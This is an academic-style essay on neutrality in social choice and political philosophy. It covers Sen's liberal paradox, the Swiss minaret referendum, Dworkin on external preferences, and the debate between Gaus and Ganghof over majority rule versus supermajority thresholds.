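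Part of the trouble is that votes contain so little information. They don't show how well off people are or how much they stand to gain. Sen therefore developed a framework that begins with numbers for each person's well-being, which can include comparisons between people. A rule in this framework could take account of Ann's poverty. However, it might still be unable to consider the nature of the options. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, review a theorem of Sen's about rules that rank the options from best to worst. It uses three conditions:

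- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible assignment of well-being to people.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is exactly as well off with one option as with another, the rule ranks the two equally.
- *Independence*: the ranking of two options depends only on people's well-being under those two.

When the domain is unrestricted, Pareto indifference and independence are together equivalent to *strong neutrality*. Under strong neutrality, people's well-being is the only feature of an option that can affect its rank, a position economists call *welfarism*.

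Strong neutrality follows from unrestricted domain, Pareto indifference and independence. Suppose one decision is whether to close a chapel or keep it open, and another, in a different situation, is whether to close a car park or keep it open. Suppose also that each person would be exactly as well off with the chapel closed as with the car park closed, and exactly as well off with the chapel open as with the car park open. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover an imaginary situation in which all four options are available with these same levels of well-being. Pareto indifference requires the rule to rank the two closures equally there, and to rank keeping the chapel open equally with keeping the car park open. The rule must therefore favour closing the chapel in the imaginary situation if and only if it favours closing the car park. Independence requires each pair to have the same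 ranking in its original situation as in the imaginary one. So the rule must treat the two original decisions alike, and it can't give any weight to the fact that the chapel is a place of worship, except through the effects on people's well-being.

None of the three conditions mentions neutrality, so someone could accept them all without noticing what they rule out. Similarly, *Arrovian Juntas* shows that if a voting system uses only people's rankings of three or more options, respects unanimity and independence, and always produces a transitive ranking, it must also be neutral. People who wrote a constitution with these conditions would get neutrality even if they didn't list it. Morreau and Weymark loosen Sen's conditions so that they apply only when the scales for measuring well-being stay the same, but the loosened conditions still leave out the nature of the options.

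A welfarist may think that ignoring the content of the options leaves out nothing important. In *Welfarism*, a reply to Sen, Ng (1981) argues that the prohibition of torture and the protection of liberty derive from a more basic concern for long-term welfare, because upholding them consistently prevents harm that would otherwise build up. On this view, closing a chapel usually does more harm than closing a car park, and a full account of everyone's welfare would include that harm.

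This is a reasonable defence of welfarism as a theory of what ultimately matters. It is a weaker defence of neutrality as a condition on voting, because a count of votes does not include the long-term effects. Ng's argument would even support telling a town to treat chapels as a special case, since voters can't calculate all the consequences each time. Reports of well-being may also be unreliable. Sen points out that people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires to what seems possible, and so appear less dissatisfied than their situation would justify.

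### Why neutrality conflicts with private rights

A guarantee that a chapel may stay open however people vote amounts to a voting rule under which one option always wins. This rule meets all of May's conditions except formal neutrality.

Rights over private matters usually work differently. If Lewd, a character in an example of Sen's, has the right to decide what he reads, he can choose either way and only his vote counts. This rule is formally neutral, but it violates anonymity.

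Neutrality across pairs turns such a right into a dictatorship. A person is *decisive* over two options if the group's ranking of them always follows that person's preference, whatever everyone else wants. Suppose Lewd is decisive over reading a book (x) and not reading it (y). Suppose also that Lewd wants the town to plant trees (z) rather than leave the street bare (w), and everyone else wants the opposite. In another profile, each person ranks x against y as they rank z against w in the vote on trees. Lewd alone then prefers x to y, but x wins because Lewd is decisive over that pair. By neutrality across pairs, the town must then plant the trees. The same reasoning works for any pair and any preferences, so Lewd is decisive over every pair.

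So two people can't both have a right of this kind. If Prude were decisive about Prude's own reading, Prude would be decisive over trees too, and the rule would have no consistent answer when Prude and Lewd disagreed about them. The derivation requires only neutrality across pairs and a rule that works for every profile.

Formal neutrality alone does not cause this difficulty. A town could let each person decide what to read and decide about the trees by majority vote. Each rule is neutral between the two sides of its own question, as in the earlier case of a town with different thresholds for trees and religious holidays. The town only has to give up using one rule for every subject, which requires looking at what the subjects are.

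### The liberal paradox

Sen's best-known result about rights, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), uses the *Pareto principle* rather than neutrality. This principle requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone does. Sen adds a very weak requirement of liberty, that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides with the same title, states a stronger version of the liberty requirement in which everyone has such a pair, but the result needs only two people. Sen proved that no rule that works for every profile can meet both requirements without sometimes producing a cycle.

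In the original example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would sooner read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. As Econlib sets out, their rankings are:

| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
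| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome the group chooses, it overrides either somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

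People who have given up neutrality across pairs still face this problem. Like neutrality, though, the Pareto principle applies to every pair of options, whatever they are about. It treats Prude's wishes about what Lewd reads the same as Prude's wishes about what Prude reads, and Sen's example depends on this.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen retold the story so that Prude and Lewd agree that Prude will read the book. According to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), which quotes the passage, this is not strictly inconsistent with liberalism. It is hard to see whose liberty a voluntary agreement violates, since people often give up the exercise of a right for something they want more. But the agreement would be hard to keep. Once Lewd has promised to leave the book alone, Prude would rather put it down than finish it, so somebody would have to make Prude go on reading.

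Saari and Petron (2019) think the cycle shows how people's choices make others worse off. When Prude refuses to read, Lewd gets his worst outcome instead of his best. When Lewd reads, the same thing happens to Prude. One of their solutions makes a person decisive only where the choice does not make someone else much worse off in this way. This removes the cycle, but it has a serious drawback for a liberal, who wants to protect religious practice and private reading especially when other people mind very much.

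Sen responds that neither principle should always win. Comparing how strongly Prude and Lewd feel would not settle the matter, because Lewd's claim to choose what to read does not depend on wanting the book more than Prude wants to keep it away. Sen suggests also considering how people themselves would weigh liberty against getting what they want. Prude might hate the thought of Lewd reading the book and still believe that this should not affect what Lewd may read.

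### Keeping rights off the ballot

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights belong in the group's ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then chooses among any possibilities that remain. Once Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, society has nothing left to rank. A town that followed this approach could use a neutral rule for everything on its ballot, because the chapel and the book would never be on it. The chapel would stay open, just as it would under the rule that one option always wins, but the town would not have to describe the guarantee as a biased vote.

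A related approach treats rights as permitted actions. Theorists such as Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, describe society as a *game form*, which lists what each person may do and the outcome of each combination of actions. A right then guarantees that certain actions are available, without guaranteeing a particular outcome.

An example from Allan Gibbard (1974) shows why the difference matters. Ann and Bob are each painting a bedroom white or yellow. Ann wants the rooms to match and Bob wants them to differ. Suppose having a right means being decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of one's own room. If both rooms are white, Bob prefers to make his yellow. Ann then prefers to make hers yellow too, Bob prefers to change his back to white, and Ann prefers to do the same, which returns them to two white rooms. Each of these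 preferences is decisive, so all four outcomes override somebody's right, even without the Pareto principle. Yet if Ann and Bob each paint their own room, nobody has interfered with either of them. The game form describes this more naturally, since Ann has a right to choose her paint but no right to matching rooms.

Sen accepts that this approach captures being in charge of one's own choices, which the older definition missed. But Sen thinks liberty also includes being able to achieve what one wants in one's private life, so a theory of permitted actions alone is incomplete. The approach does not remove the liberal paradox either. If Prude and Lewd each act as they like, Prude refuses the book and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred that Prude read it instead of Lewd. Nozick's view has the same consequence, but its defenders can reply that the two remain free to make a deal,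 and that if they don't, nobody else has the authority to impose one.

These proposals keep neutrality but restrict the agenda to which it applies. Sen likewise regards voting procedures as natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions, but unsuitable for many other kinds of social judgment. Deciding what belongs on the agenda is harder. If the town holds a neutral vote on whether the chapel is a public matter, the majority has the power that the restriction was meant to remove. If the town decides another way, it needs a reason for treating chapels differently from car parks, and people with different ideas of a good life may not accept the same reason.

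## Neutrality between conceptions of the good, and whether majority rule has it

A town that votes on whether its chapel may stay open is using a formally neutral rule, but many liberals would say that a neutral state would not hold the vote. They disagree about whether such a state must be neutral in the effects of its laws, the aims behind them, the reasons for them or the way they treat people. The philosopher Richard Arneson complained that the neutrality some writers defend is not the neutrality that others attack, so majority rule needs a separate test for each version. The rule and its results also need separate tests, because a town could have neutral grounds for deciding things by majority and still pass laws that favour one way of life.

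### Effects

A state meets *neutrality of effect* if its policies do not make any conception of the good more successful than its rivals, or if it offsets any advantage they create. Patten distinguishes two measures of success: how many people hold a conception, and how easy it is to live by. Planting a row of trees might not convert any economizers, but it would still make the aesthetes' way of life easier.

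Hardly anyone defends neutrality of effect, though Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, names four authors who do. John Rawls called it impracticable, since any set of institutions will influence which ways of life last. Even the basic liberties have unequal effects, because a boring way of life does better where the law stops people from leaving it, as Patten points out.

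Equal effects are also hard to define. Tahzib describes Britain as 60 percent Christian, 25 percent atheist, 5 percent Muslim and 2 percent Hindu. If neutrality required equal success, the state would apparently have to even out these numbers. If it required keeping the present proportions, the state would preserve whatever earlier governments had achieved by taking sides. Even so, Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, thinks philosophers dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly. Tahzib partly agrees, because if effects didn't matter at all, we couldn't fault a state whose laws together pushed public life towards a single worldview.

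Majority rule does badly on this test whenever votes follow conceptions of the good, because the conception with more followers then wins. How badly depends on the baseline. The aesthetes lose two decisions out of four compared with taking turns, but they lose nothing compared with having no town government, since nobody would then have planted the trees or repaired the fountain.

### Aims and reasons

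*Neutrality of aim* forbids the state to adopt a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. In a 1988 essay, reprinted in *Rights* (Nino 1992), Rawls considers three versions, adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. One requires the state to give everyone an equal opportunity to pursue whatever conception they hold. Another forbids it to do anything intended to favour a particular conception. The most demanding forbids it to do anything that makes people more likely to adopt a particular conception, unless it compensates for the effect. Rawls accepts the ban on intended favouritism. With some hedging, he also accepts equal opportunity, but only for conceptions that respect the principles of justice. He rejects the most demanding version for the same reason he rejects neutrality of effect.

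Critics have asked whose aims these are. George Sher questioned how the legitimacy of an old law could depend on the "mental processes of long-dead persons." Matthew Kramer, who defends neutrality of aim, replies that we can infer a law's aim from its wording, its context and what officials said about it. This works less well for a referendum, because legislators explain their reasons in debates, but a ballot in favour of an established church does not show whether the voter hopes to save souls or wants the church building repaired.

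If a town adopts majority rule only to settle its disputes peacefully, the rule passes this test. It would fail if the economizers had proposed it after finding that they were the majority. In both cases, the rule lets people vote to promote their own way of life.

Tahzib says that most liberals now prefer *neutrality of justification*, and lists Charles Larmore, Dworkin and Rawls among its supporters. Under this principle, the state may not justify its policies by claiming that one conception of the good is better than another. Larmore grounds it in a norm of rational dialogue, under which people who disagree fall back on premises they share. Some versions apply to the reasons that officials actually gave in public, while others require only that a good neutral reason exist, even if nobody mentioned it.

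This kind of neutrality is rather easy to achieve. It permits the established church in Patten's example, whose founders only wanted citizens to respect the state's authority. Tahzib adds the case of nation-building, in which governments promote an official language, a core curriculum and national holidays for the sake of social cohesion, and thereby also promote a national way of life. One could insist that such policies are neutral, because if Alf needs potassium and eats a banana instead of a pear, perhaps he prefers only the potassium. Tahzib answers that Alf still preferred the banana in an obvious sense.

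Defenders of majority rule have their strongest case here, because they can justify the rule by the equality of voters without mentioning the good life. "More people wanted it" doesn't mention a conception of the good either, but if it were enough to justify a law, every law that a majority passed would be neutral in its justification, including a law closing the chapel. The requirement of neutrality would then rule out nothing a majority could do. A supporter of neutrality of justification therefore has to say that the number of votes is a reason to accept the town's decision but does not justify the law itself. This distinction is sensible, and it implies that a majority cannot make a law neutral by voting for it.

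### Treatment and procedure

Patten proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions. It compares how the state's policies treat each conception, whereas neutrality of effect compares how each fares as a result. A philanthropist with two projects could give them equal sums, or whatever sums would make them equally successful, and Patten wants the state to do something like the former. If the state taxes the goods that one way of life requires at 15 percent and those that its rival requires at 25 percent, it has treated the two unequally, even if nobody changes their way of life as a result.

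Suppose a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. On Patten's view, the authority has still been neutral, because both groups have the same right to book the field. Neutrality, on this view, rests on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good. That value gives the state a strong reason to be neutral, but other considerations can outweigh it.

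Majority rule resembles the field in that the aesthetes have the same right to vote as everyone else but, like the cricketers, are too few to get much use out of it. The rule therefore seems to meet neutrality of treatment. Its results are harder to judge. One of Patten's strategies for equal treatment is for the state not to provide particular goods, and the economizers could say that the town has done this. They could argue that it backs nobody's way of life and that people who like trees may plant them in their own gardens. The argument is better for trees than for pollution controls, since an aesthete can't buy clean air for one house. It would also fail if the town spent the savings on something that only economizers wanted.

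Rawls also discusses *procedural neutrality*. A procedure is neutral in this sense if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones, such as impartiality, consistency between similar cases, and equal opportunity for both sides to present their case. He says his own theory is not procedurally neutral "without important qualifications," because its principles of justice express much more than procedural values. It has only "a kind of procedural neutrality," in that it is meant to find common ground between people with different doctrines.

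Majority rule has a better claim to procedural neutrality than Rawls's theory does. Anonymity and formal neutrality are forms of impartiality, and neutrality across pairs is a form of consistency. But none of May's conditions requires that the losing side be heard. Rawls's list also contains nothing like positive responsiveness, so a separate argument is needed to show that one extra supporter should settle a dispute, an idea Saunders doubted.

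In one respect, May's condition covers more than any of the liberal conditions. Liberals usually extend neutrality only to *permissible* conceptions of the good, those consistent with justice. Patten excludes conceptions hostile to other people's freedom to live by their own conceptions. Majority rule counts every ballot equally, including that of someone who wants to persecute heretics.

### Four combinations

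An arrangement can have formal neutrality alone, substantive neutrality alone, both or neither. In this table, "equal treatment" means what Patten means by it.

| Arrangement | Does reversing every vote reverse the result? | Does it treat conceptions of the good equally? |
|---|---|---|
| A majority vote establishes a church | Yes | No |
| The constitution forbids establishing any church, however people vote | No | Yes |
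| A majority vote decides whether the financial year starts in January or April | Yes | Yes |
| A bill needs a majority, and the high priest can veto it | No | No |

The constitutional ban, like a guarantee for the chapel, makes one option win however people vote. Some people will dispute the "yes" in its row because the ban is not neutral in its effects. A believer who thinks a good life is possible only in a Christian commonwealth loses something that an atheist does not. But the ban is equal in Patten's sense because it withholds the same privilege from every church.

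The vote on the financial year is an easy example of both kinds of neutrality. Its subject does not affect any way of life, so a coin toss or a decree would also have been neutral between ways of life.

The priest's veto is neutral in neither sense. Suppose 99 people want to open the swimming baths on holy days and the priest does not. The bill fails. If everyone switches sides, only the priest wants the baths open, and the bill fails again for lack of a majority, so the veto is not formally neutral. The town could restore formal neutrality by letting the priest alone decide every question, because a dictatorship is formally neutral. But nobody would call that rule neutral about religion or be able to justify it by impartiality, so formal neutrality does not guarantee even procedural neutrality.

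### The Swiss vote on minarets

On 29 November 2009 the Swiss voted to add a sentence to their constitution forbidding the construction of minarets. About 1.54 million people (57.5 percent) voted for the ban and 1.13 million against. A constitutional amendment in Switzerland also needs a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each, for a total of 23, and each canton's vote is decided by a majority of its voters. The ban won 19½ of the 23 and became law.

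This rule meets two of May's four conditions. It is decisive, because an amendment always either passes or fails. It is positively responsive, because an extra vote in favour can never defeat an amendment that was passing, and the rule never produces a tie that a single vote would have to break. It is not anonymous, because Uri, with about 35,000 people, has the same vote as Zurich, with well over a million. If a supporter in Uri and an opponent in Zurich exchanged ballots, the national total would stay the same but Uri's result might change.

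The rule is not formally neutral either, as a vote in November 2020 shows. A proposal to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad was supported by 50.7 percent of voters but failed because it won only 8½ cantonal votes. If everyone had voted the other way, it would have had 49.3 percent and still failed. The minaret vote doesn't show this lack of neutrality, because reversing every ballot would have defeated the ban.

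So the rule was formally biased against the ban, which passed anyway. Extra hurdles for change give a minority little protection from a majority that is large and spread across most of the country.

Whether the law was neutral depends on which kind of substantive neutrality we use. Its effects on how Muslims could live were perhaps small, since they could still build mosques and worship in them, and the four existing minarets stayed up. Its supporters said that the minaret was a symbol of political power and not a religious necessity. If that had been a good reason, the ban might have satisfied neutrality of justification. But it clearly fails neutrality of treatment, because churches could still build towers under the ordinary planning rules. That seems to be the right verdict, and an advantage of Patten's version is that we can reach it without a theory of what the voters were thinking.

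Many of the Muslims in Switzerland were not citizens and could not vote. May's conditions would not have protected them even if the rule had met all four, because anonymity applies only to voters.

### Votes about how other people should live

Most people who voted for the minaret ban were voting about how others should live, since few of them can have had any use for a minaret themselves. Dworkin argued that majority rule can treat people unfairly when it counts such votes. He distinguishes *personal preferences*, which are about the goods and liberties a person wants for themselves, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people should have. Dworkin thinks a government fails in its duty to show everyone equal concern and respect if external preferences tip the balance against somebody's liberty. Even if the losers' votes had full weight, they are denied that liberty because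 of other people's contempt for their way of life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out this argument, in order to reject it, in a 1979 essay that Nino also reprints.

In principle, the town should leave external preferences out of the count, but it cannot, because ballots do not show people's motives. Dworkin's remedy is to protect as rights the liberties that would probably lose a vote because of external preferences, such as freedom of speech or of sexual relations. He does not include the freedom to contract to work more than ten hours a day, because he thinks personal preferences can justify restricting it.

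Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences has some strange results. If a white applicant wants a law school to exclude black students because he prefers white company, Dworkin treats the preference as external, since it depends on prejudice. If the applicant wants them excluded only to improve his own chances of a place, Dworkin treats the preference as personal and counts it.

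Dworkin said that including external preferences is "a form of double counting." When non-swimmers support a new pool, the swimmers' wishes seem to count once through their own votes and again through their neighbours'. Hart replies that everyone still has one vote, and that ignoring the non-swimmers would be "undercounting." His example is the 1967 law that partly decriminalized sex between men in England. The support of heterosexuals with nothing to gain from the reform may well have been decisive, and a ban on external preferences would have discarded that support along with the opponents' hostility. Hart also points out that if liberties become rights only when prejudice threatens them, a society will have fewer rights as it becomes more tolerant.

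Hart also does not accept that losing such a vote is an insult. It may mean only that the losers are too few and need to persuade more people, as the reformers in England did after several defeats. He admits that this is no comfort where prejudice has turned the majority into a bloc that won't listen.

Another reply denies that votes are simply preferences. Many voters think they are answering a question about what would be best for everyone. If that is the question, votes about other people are what the town asked for, and someone who considers only their own interests has misunderstood it. The legal scholar John Ely noticed that Dworkin's scheme would exclude even utilitarians, who decide what to support by considering what everybody wants.

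Discarding these votes would also be taking sides. Suppose Ann thinks religion is a private matter, while Bob thinks people can live well only in a community that worships together. Bob, unlike Ann, can't express his whole view by voting only about his own life. Dworkin could answer that the restriction applies equally to everyone's external preferences, including those of liberals, and that its unequal effects don't matter. But a defender of majority rule would give the aesthetes the same answer.

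Hart seems right that a vote is not objectionable merely because it concerns other people. The contempt behind some votes is a more serious problem. Calling those votes judgements about the common good does not remove the contempt, since a person can sincerely judge that Muslims matter less. *Waldron on Democracy* reports a position of Dworkin's that doesn't require anyone to sort preferences. On this view, even people with a vote can hardly be expected to regard majority decisions as legitimate if they know the rest of the community does not take their interests seriously.

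The argument about external preferences would give the aesthetes little help. The economizers vote to save their own money, which is a personal preference, and they outvote the aesthetes every time.

### Should the state be neutral at all?

Perfectionists think governments should not be neutral between conceptions of the good. Liberals often defend neutrality by appealing to personal autonomy, but Raz, a perfectionist, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. They need good options to choose from, and some of these will disappear without public support. On this argument, a government that cares about autonomy has a reason to favor some conceptions over others.

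In *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003), Arneson argues that neutrality fails in each of its usual forms. He objects that requiring policies to have neutral effects rules out even the basic liberties, while requiring only that the reasons for them be neutral can allow an established church. Patten accepts both criticisms and designed neutrality of treatment to avoid them, so Arneson's case is incomplete unless that version fails too.

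Wall complains that neutrality makes us "cordon off political morality from our best understanding of human flourishing." If we know something about what makes a life go well, it is odd to forbid the government to use that knowledge. The government could promote a good without coercion, despite the common worry that it would force its view on people. Wall imagines a state subsidy funded by a voluntary lottery, so that no one pays for it against their will.

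Kramer raises a different worry, comparing a government that tries to improve its citizens to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire the neighbours to live properly. Tahzib, who sides with the perfectionists, answers that the comparison begs the question, because if the state has a duty to help people live well, it is not meddling by doing so.

If the perfectionists are right, a majority does nothing wrong merely by favouring one way of life, and majority rule is not at fault for allowing it. On Patten's more moderate view, allowing it is a fault, but one that other considerations can excuse, perhaps including the price of the trees. But perfectionism does not support majority rule either, because a perfectionist wants the state to favour the better way of life, and a vote shows only which one has more supporters. On the perfectionist view, the aesthetes could no longer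 complain that the town keeps taking sides, but they could complain that it takes the wrong side if they can show that people live better on a street with trees than with a slightly lower tax bill.

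## Whether liberal neutrality requires majority rule or a higher threshold

Liberals who want the state to be neutral between ways of life disagree about which voting rule this requires. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman used May's conditions to argue in 1980 that such neutrality supports majority rule. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that laws should be harder to pass than to block. If Gaus is right, a state has to give up formal neutrality to be substantively neutral.

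### Ackerman's case for majority rule

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State*, Ackerman argues that people who hold power over others must answer any challenge to it with a reason. A reason doesn't count if it requires them to claim that their conception of the good is better than the challenger's, or that they are superior people. The economizers could tell the aesthetes that trees cost money, but not that thrift is nobler than a love of beauty.

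The argument for majority rule, slightly reconstructed, goes like this:

1. The ballot contains only options that exploit nobody.
2. People still disagree about these options, and the group has to choose one.
3. If some people's votes counted for more, they would have to defend their extra power, and they may not do so by claiming to be better than everyone else. So the rule should be anonymous.
4. If one option had an advantage, its supporters would have to defend that too, and they may not do so by claiming that their conception of the good is better. So the rule should be formally neutral.
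5. If the rule must also be decisive and positively responsive, May's theorem leaves only majority rule.

*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) connects anonymity and neutrality with Ackerman's principle that each citizen's "opinion is at least as good as any other's."

Ackerman's principle rules out some defences of a supermajority rule but not all of them, so it does not establish formal neutrality. Someone could defend an advantage for the status quo by saying that change is expensive and that people have made plans around the present law. This may be a bad argument, but it makes no claim about the good life, so the principle does not exclude it.

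Ackerman's principle does not support positive responsiveness. He in effect admits this by conceding that a suitable lottery, in which extra votes improve an option's chances without guaranteeing that it wins, would also qualify. Amar (1984), who worked out lottery voting in detail, counts Ackerman's suggestion as a prototype but thinks the method is workable only for choosing representatives, not for deciding issues. Even if Amar is right, his objection is practical, and Ackerman's principle alone still allows several rules, including majority rule.

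This scheme protects minorities mostly by restricting what goes on the ballot, which would presumably exclude a ban on minarets. But somebody has to decide which options are exploitative. The economizers might say that taxing them for lime trees they don't want exploits them, and an aesthete with asthma might say the same about dirty air. A majority vote on this question fails for the same reason as it did with the chapel, since the 75 economizers could strike the trees off the ballot. Letting any citizen remove an option by calling it exploitative may soon leave no options on the ballot.

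The town could leave the question to judges, but the aesthetes could challenge the judges' power, and judges who disagreed would need a voting rule of their own. Ackerman could reply that the judges only apply the test for legitimate reasons, and that anyone can check their work. That reply seems fair for religious persecution. But for trees and taxes, the people who draw the line may decide more than the voters do.

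### Gaus's case against it

Gaus's argument begins with coercion, which Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* connects to neutrality. Respecting people as free and equal means not forcing them to act against their own best reasoning, and they reason from very different beliefs and values. A neutral state therefore coerces people only when each of them has sufficient reason, from their own point of view, to accept it. It could not close a chapel on the ground that prayer is a waste of time, because the worshippers have no reason to accept that claim. Its laws may still have unequal effects.

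In *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, Ganghof (2012) sets out the two principles Gaus relies on. The first is that coercive laws are legitimate only if every member of a suitably idealized public has adequate reason to accept them. The second is that liberty is the default, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to coerce. Gaus applies both strictly. Every law must meet this standard of justification, not just the constitution, and a religious person's religious reasons can be enough to defeat a law.

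Gaus argues that some laws can survive this, because people can agree on abstract principles and disagree mainly about how to apply them. Each problem then has an *eligible set* of laws, which we can find in two steps. For example, three neighbours might have a problem with loud music at night and four possible laws to choose from: a total ban on amplified music, a ban after ten o'clock, a ban after eleven, and a ban after eleven that also requires a permit for playing earlier.

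| Citizen | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | total ban | ten | eleven | eleven with permits | no law |
| Bob | eleven | eleven with permits | ten | no law | total ban |
| Carol | ten | eleven | eleven with permits | no law | total ban |

First, we remove any law that everyone ranks below some other law. All three prefer eleven o'clock without permits to eleven o'clock with them, so we remove the version with permits. Then we remove any law that at least one person ranks below having no law. Bob and Carol would rather have no law than a total ban, so we remove the ban too, although it is Ann's favourite. The other two laws form the eligible set, and Gaus's principles give no way to decide which of them is better. The neighbours therefore need an umpire to pick one, and Gaus gives that role to democracy.

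The set becomes empty if Dan moves in and would rather put up with any amount of noise than give the police a reason to knock on doors. Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, argues that reasonable people are so diverse that no law would have everyone's support, so none would be legitimate by Gaus's standard. Lister (2011) makes the milder point that reasonable people will disagree about which laws are in the set, partly because they measure coercion differently.

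Gaus expects such disagreement, and his case for a higher threshold depends on it. The umpire can make two kinds of error. It can pass a law from outside the eligible set, which Gaus calls tyrannical, or it can pass nothing when the set contains at least one law. Misguided reformers cause the first error and misguided conservatives the second. Gaus thinks it is worse to coerce people without justification than to leave them without a law they had reason to accept, so the procedure should make it harder for reformers to win. If Betty complains that she keeps losing because she wants new laws, Gaus thinks we can give her a good reason why she does. His example of such a law is the Clintons' health-care plan, whose opponents denied that there was a crisis.

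### Ganghof's reply

Ganghof accepts Gaus's principles for the sake of argument and denies that they lead to a supermajority rule. Suppose first that everyone knows which laws are eligible. In a town of 100 people, 60 want music to stop at ten o'clock and 40 want it to stop at eleven, but all 100 prefer either law to none. If a law needs 51 votes, the ten o'clock law passes. If it needs 67 and nobody gives way, neither law passes, which is the outcome everyone likes least. The higher threshold doesn't block any tyrannical laws here, because an eligible law is by definition one that everyone prefers to no law.

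The harder case is when people disagree about what is eligible. Suppose 60 people think a law is justified and 40 think it is tyrannical. They vote on passing the law if it is not yet in force, and on repealing it if it is.

| Is the law in force now? | For the law | Against it | Outcome if change needs 51 votes | Outcome if change needs 67 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60 | 40 | law | no law |
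| No | 40 | 60 | no law | no law |
| Yes | 60 | 40 | law | law |
| Yes | 40 | 60 | no law | law |

With a threshold of 51, the town has the law when 60 people want it and doesn't have it when 60 people oppose it. (A 50–50 split would favour the status quo, which is a very small departure from neutrality.) With a threshold of 67, the town keeps whatever it had, so changing 60 votes for the law to 40 makes no difference in either pair of rows.

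The last row is a problem for Gaus, because 60 people are living under a law they consider tyrannical, and the rule meant to protect them from coercion keeps that law in force. Ganghof's main point is that someone can hold that coercion always needs a special justification and still see no reason to make legislation difficult, because legislation often reduces coercion. To cut a tax rate from 80 percent to 20 percent, for example, a state has to pass a law, and a supermajority rule makes that harder.

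Gaus could allow repeal by simple majority and keep the high threshold for new laws. That would deal with the last row, but many reforms replace one coercive law with another, as the tax cut does. Gaus says that if a new law coerces a large group much less and a small group slightly more, the small group is still owed a justification. Ganghof agrees, and adds that the large group would be owed one too if the old law stayed. On his view, citizens are coerced each time officials enforce a law, not when the legislature votes on it, and the coercion needs a justification for as long as enforcement continues.

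A consistent minority veto would have to cover existing laws as well as new ones. If 35 percent of voters could block a new law, 35 percent should also be able to strike down an existing one. Ganghof doubts that this would be stable. He also mentions a milder alternative in which every law expires after some years unless the legislature passes it again, though this would take up much of the legislature's time.

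Gaus also accepts a harm principle. Once we have shown that Betty's conduct harms others, she must justify being free to continue. A legislature could try to follow this principle by voting twice, first with a high threshold for finding that something is harmful, and then with a presumption in favour of regulating it. But legislators who feared strict rules for banks would then have a reason to deny in the first vote that banks were doing any harm, whatever they thought. Ganghof concludes that one majority vote on the whole question is at least as reasonable.

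These arguments do not prove that majority rule is best. Ganghof needs to show only that the case for a higher threshold is open to reasonable doubt, because Gaus had written in 1996 that any political inequality requires a conclusive justification. Gaus used this standard to reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give some citizens extra votes, but did not apply it to his own proposal. If equality is the default when choosing between procedures, and the arguments for departing from it are disputable, the default stands. Ganghof makes an exception for special conditions such as structural (persistent) minorities. He also leaves open whether another neutral procedure might be fairer than majority rule, which makes his position close to Ackerman's.

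The reply works only against someone who accepts equality as the default. Gaus no longer relies on that default in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), which extends the idea of an eligible set to moral rules. He says there that people may reasonably rank democratic systems differently, and that each country's history selects one of them. Ganghof answers that without a principle of political equality, it is also hard to exclude undemocratic systems. Before 1971, women could not vote in Swiss federal elections, yet Switzerland arguably protected basic rights. Gaus's later theory seems to imply that the demand for women's suffrage there was only one contestable preference among others, which is a serious objection to defending a higher threshold this way.

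### Who benefits from the status quo?

A rule that favours the status quo also favours the people who want to keep it. In *The tyranny of the super majority*, McGann (2002) uses this point to argue against the common belief that higher thresholds protect minorities. Higher thresholds protect some minorities, but they cannot give every group an advantage over every other.

In one of McGann's examples, eight voters form two groups of three and one group of two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the smallest group is as useful an ally as the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it together, but neither can pass it with the smallest group alone. The higher threshold removes all of the smallest group's bargaining power, though many people would expect it to help that group. If a proposal needs seven votes, all three groups must support it, and whoever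 had influence when the present arrangement began keeps the benefit.

More generally, McGann shows that raising the threshold can worsen, but never improve, the worst outcome that a voter could be unable to overturn, even by joining with others. This is because fewer coalitions are large enough to change anything. So people who did not know their position in society, and who wanted above all to avoid the worst, should choose a simple majority, the lowest workable threshold.

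The result is correct, but the protection comes from being able to find allies, and the aesthetes can't find any while the 75 economizers stick together. If change needed 76 votes, the aesthetes could at least stop the town from cutting down its existing trees, though they still couldn't get it to plant new ones.

It is also hard to know what a supermajority rule will protect, because it fixes the wording of the law, and the effects of that wording can change. McGann's example is intellectual property rules that seemed reasonable when employees stayed with one firm for life but cause serious problems when people change jobs often.

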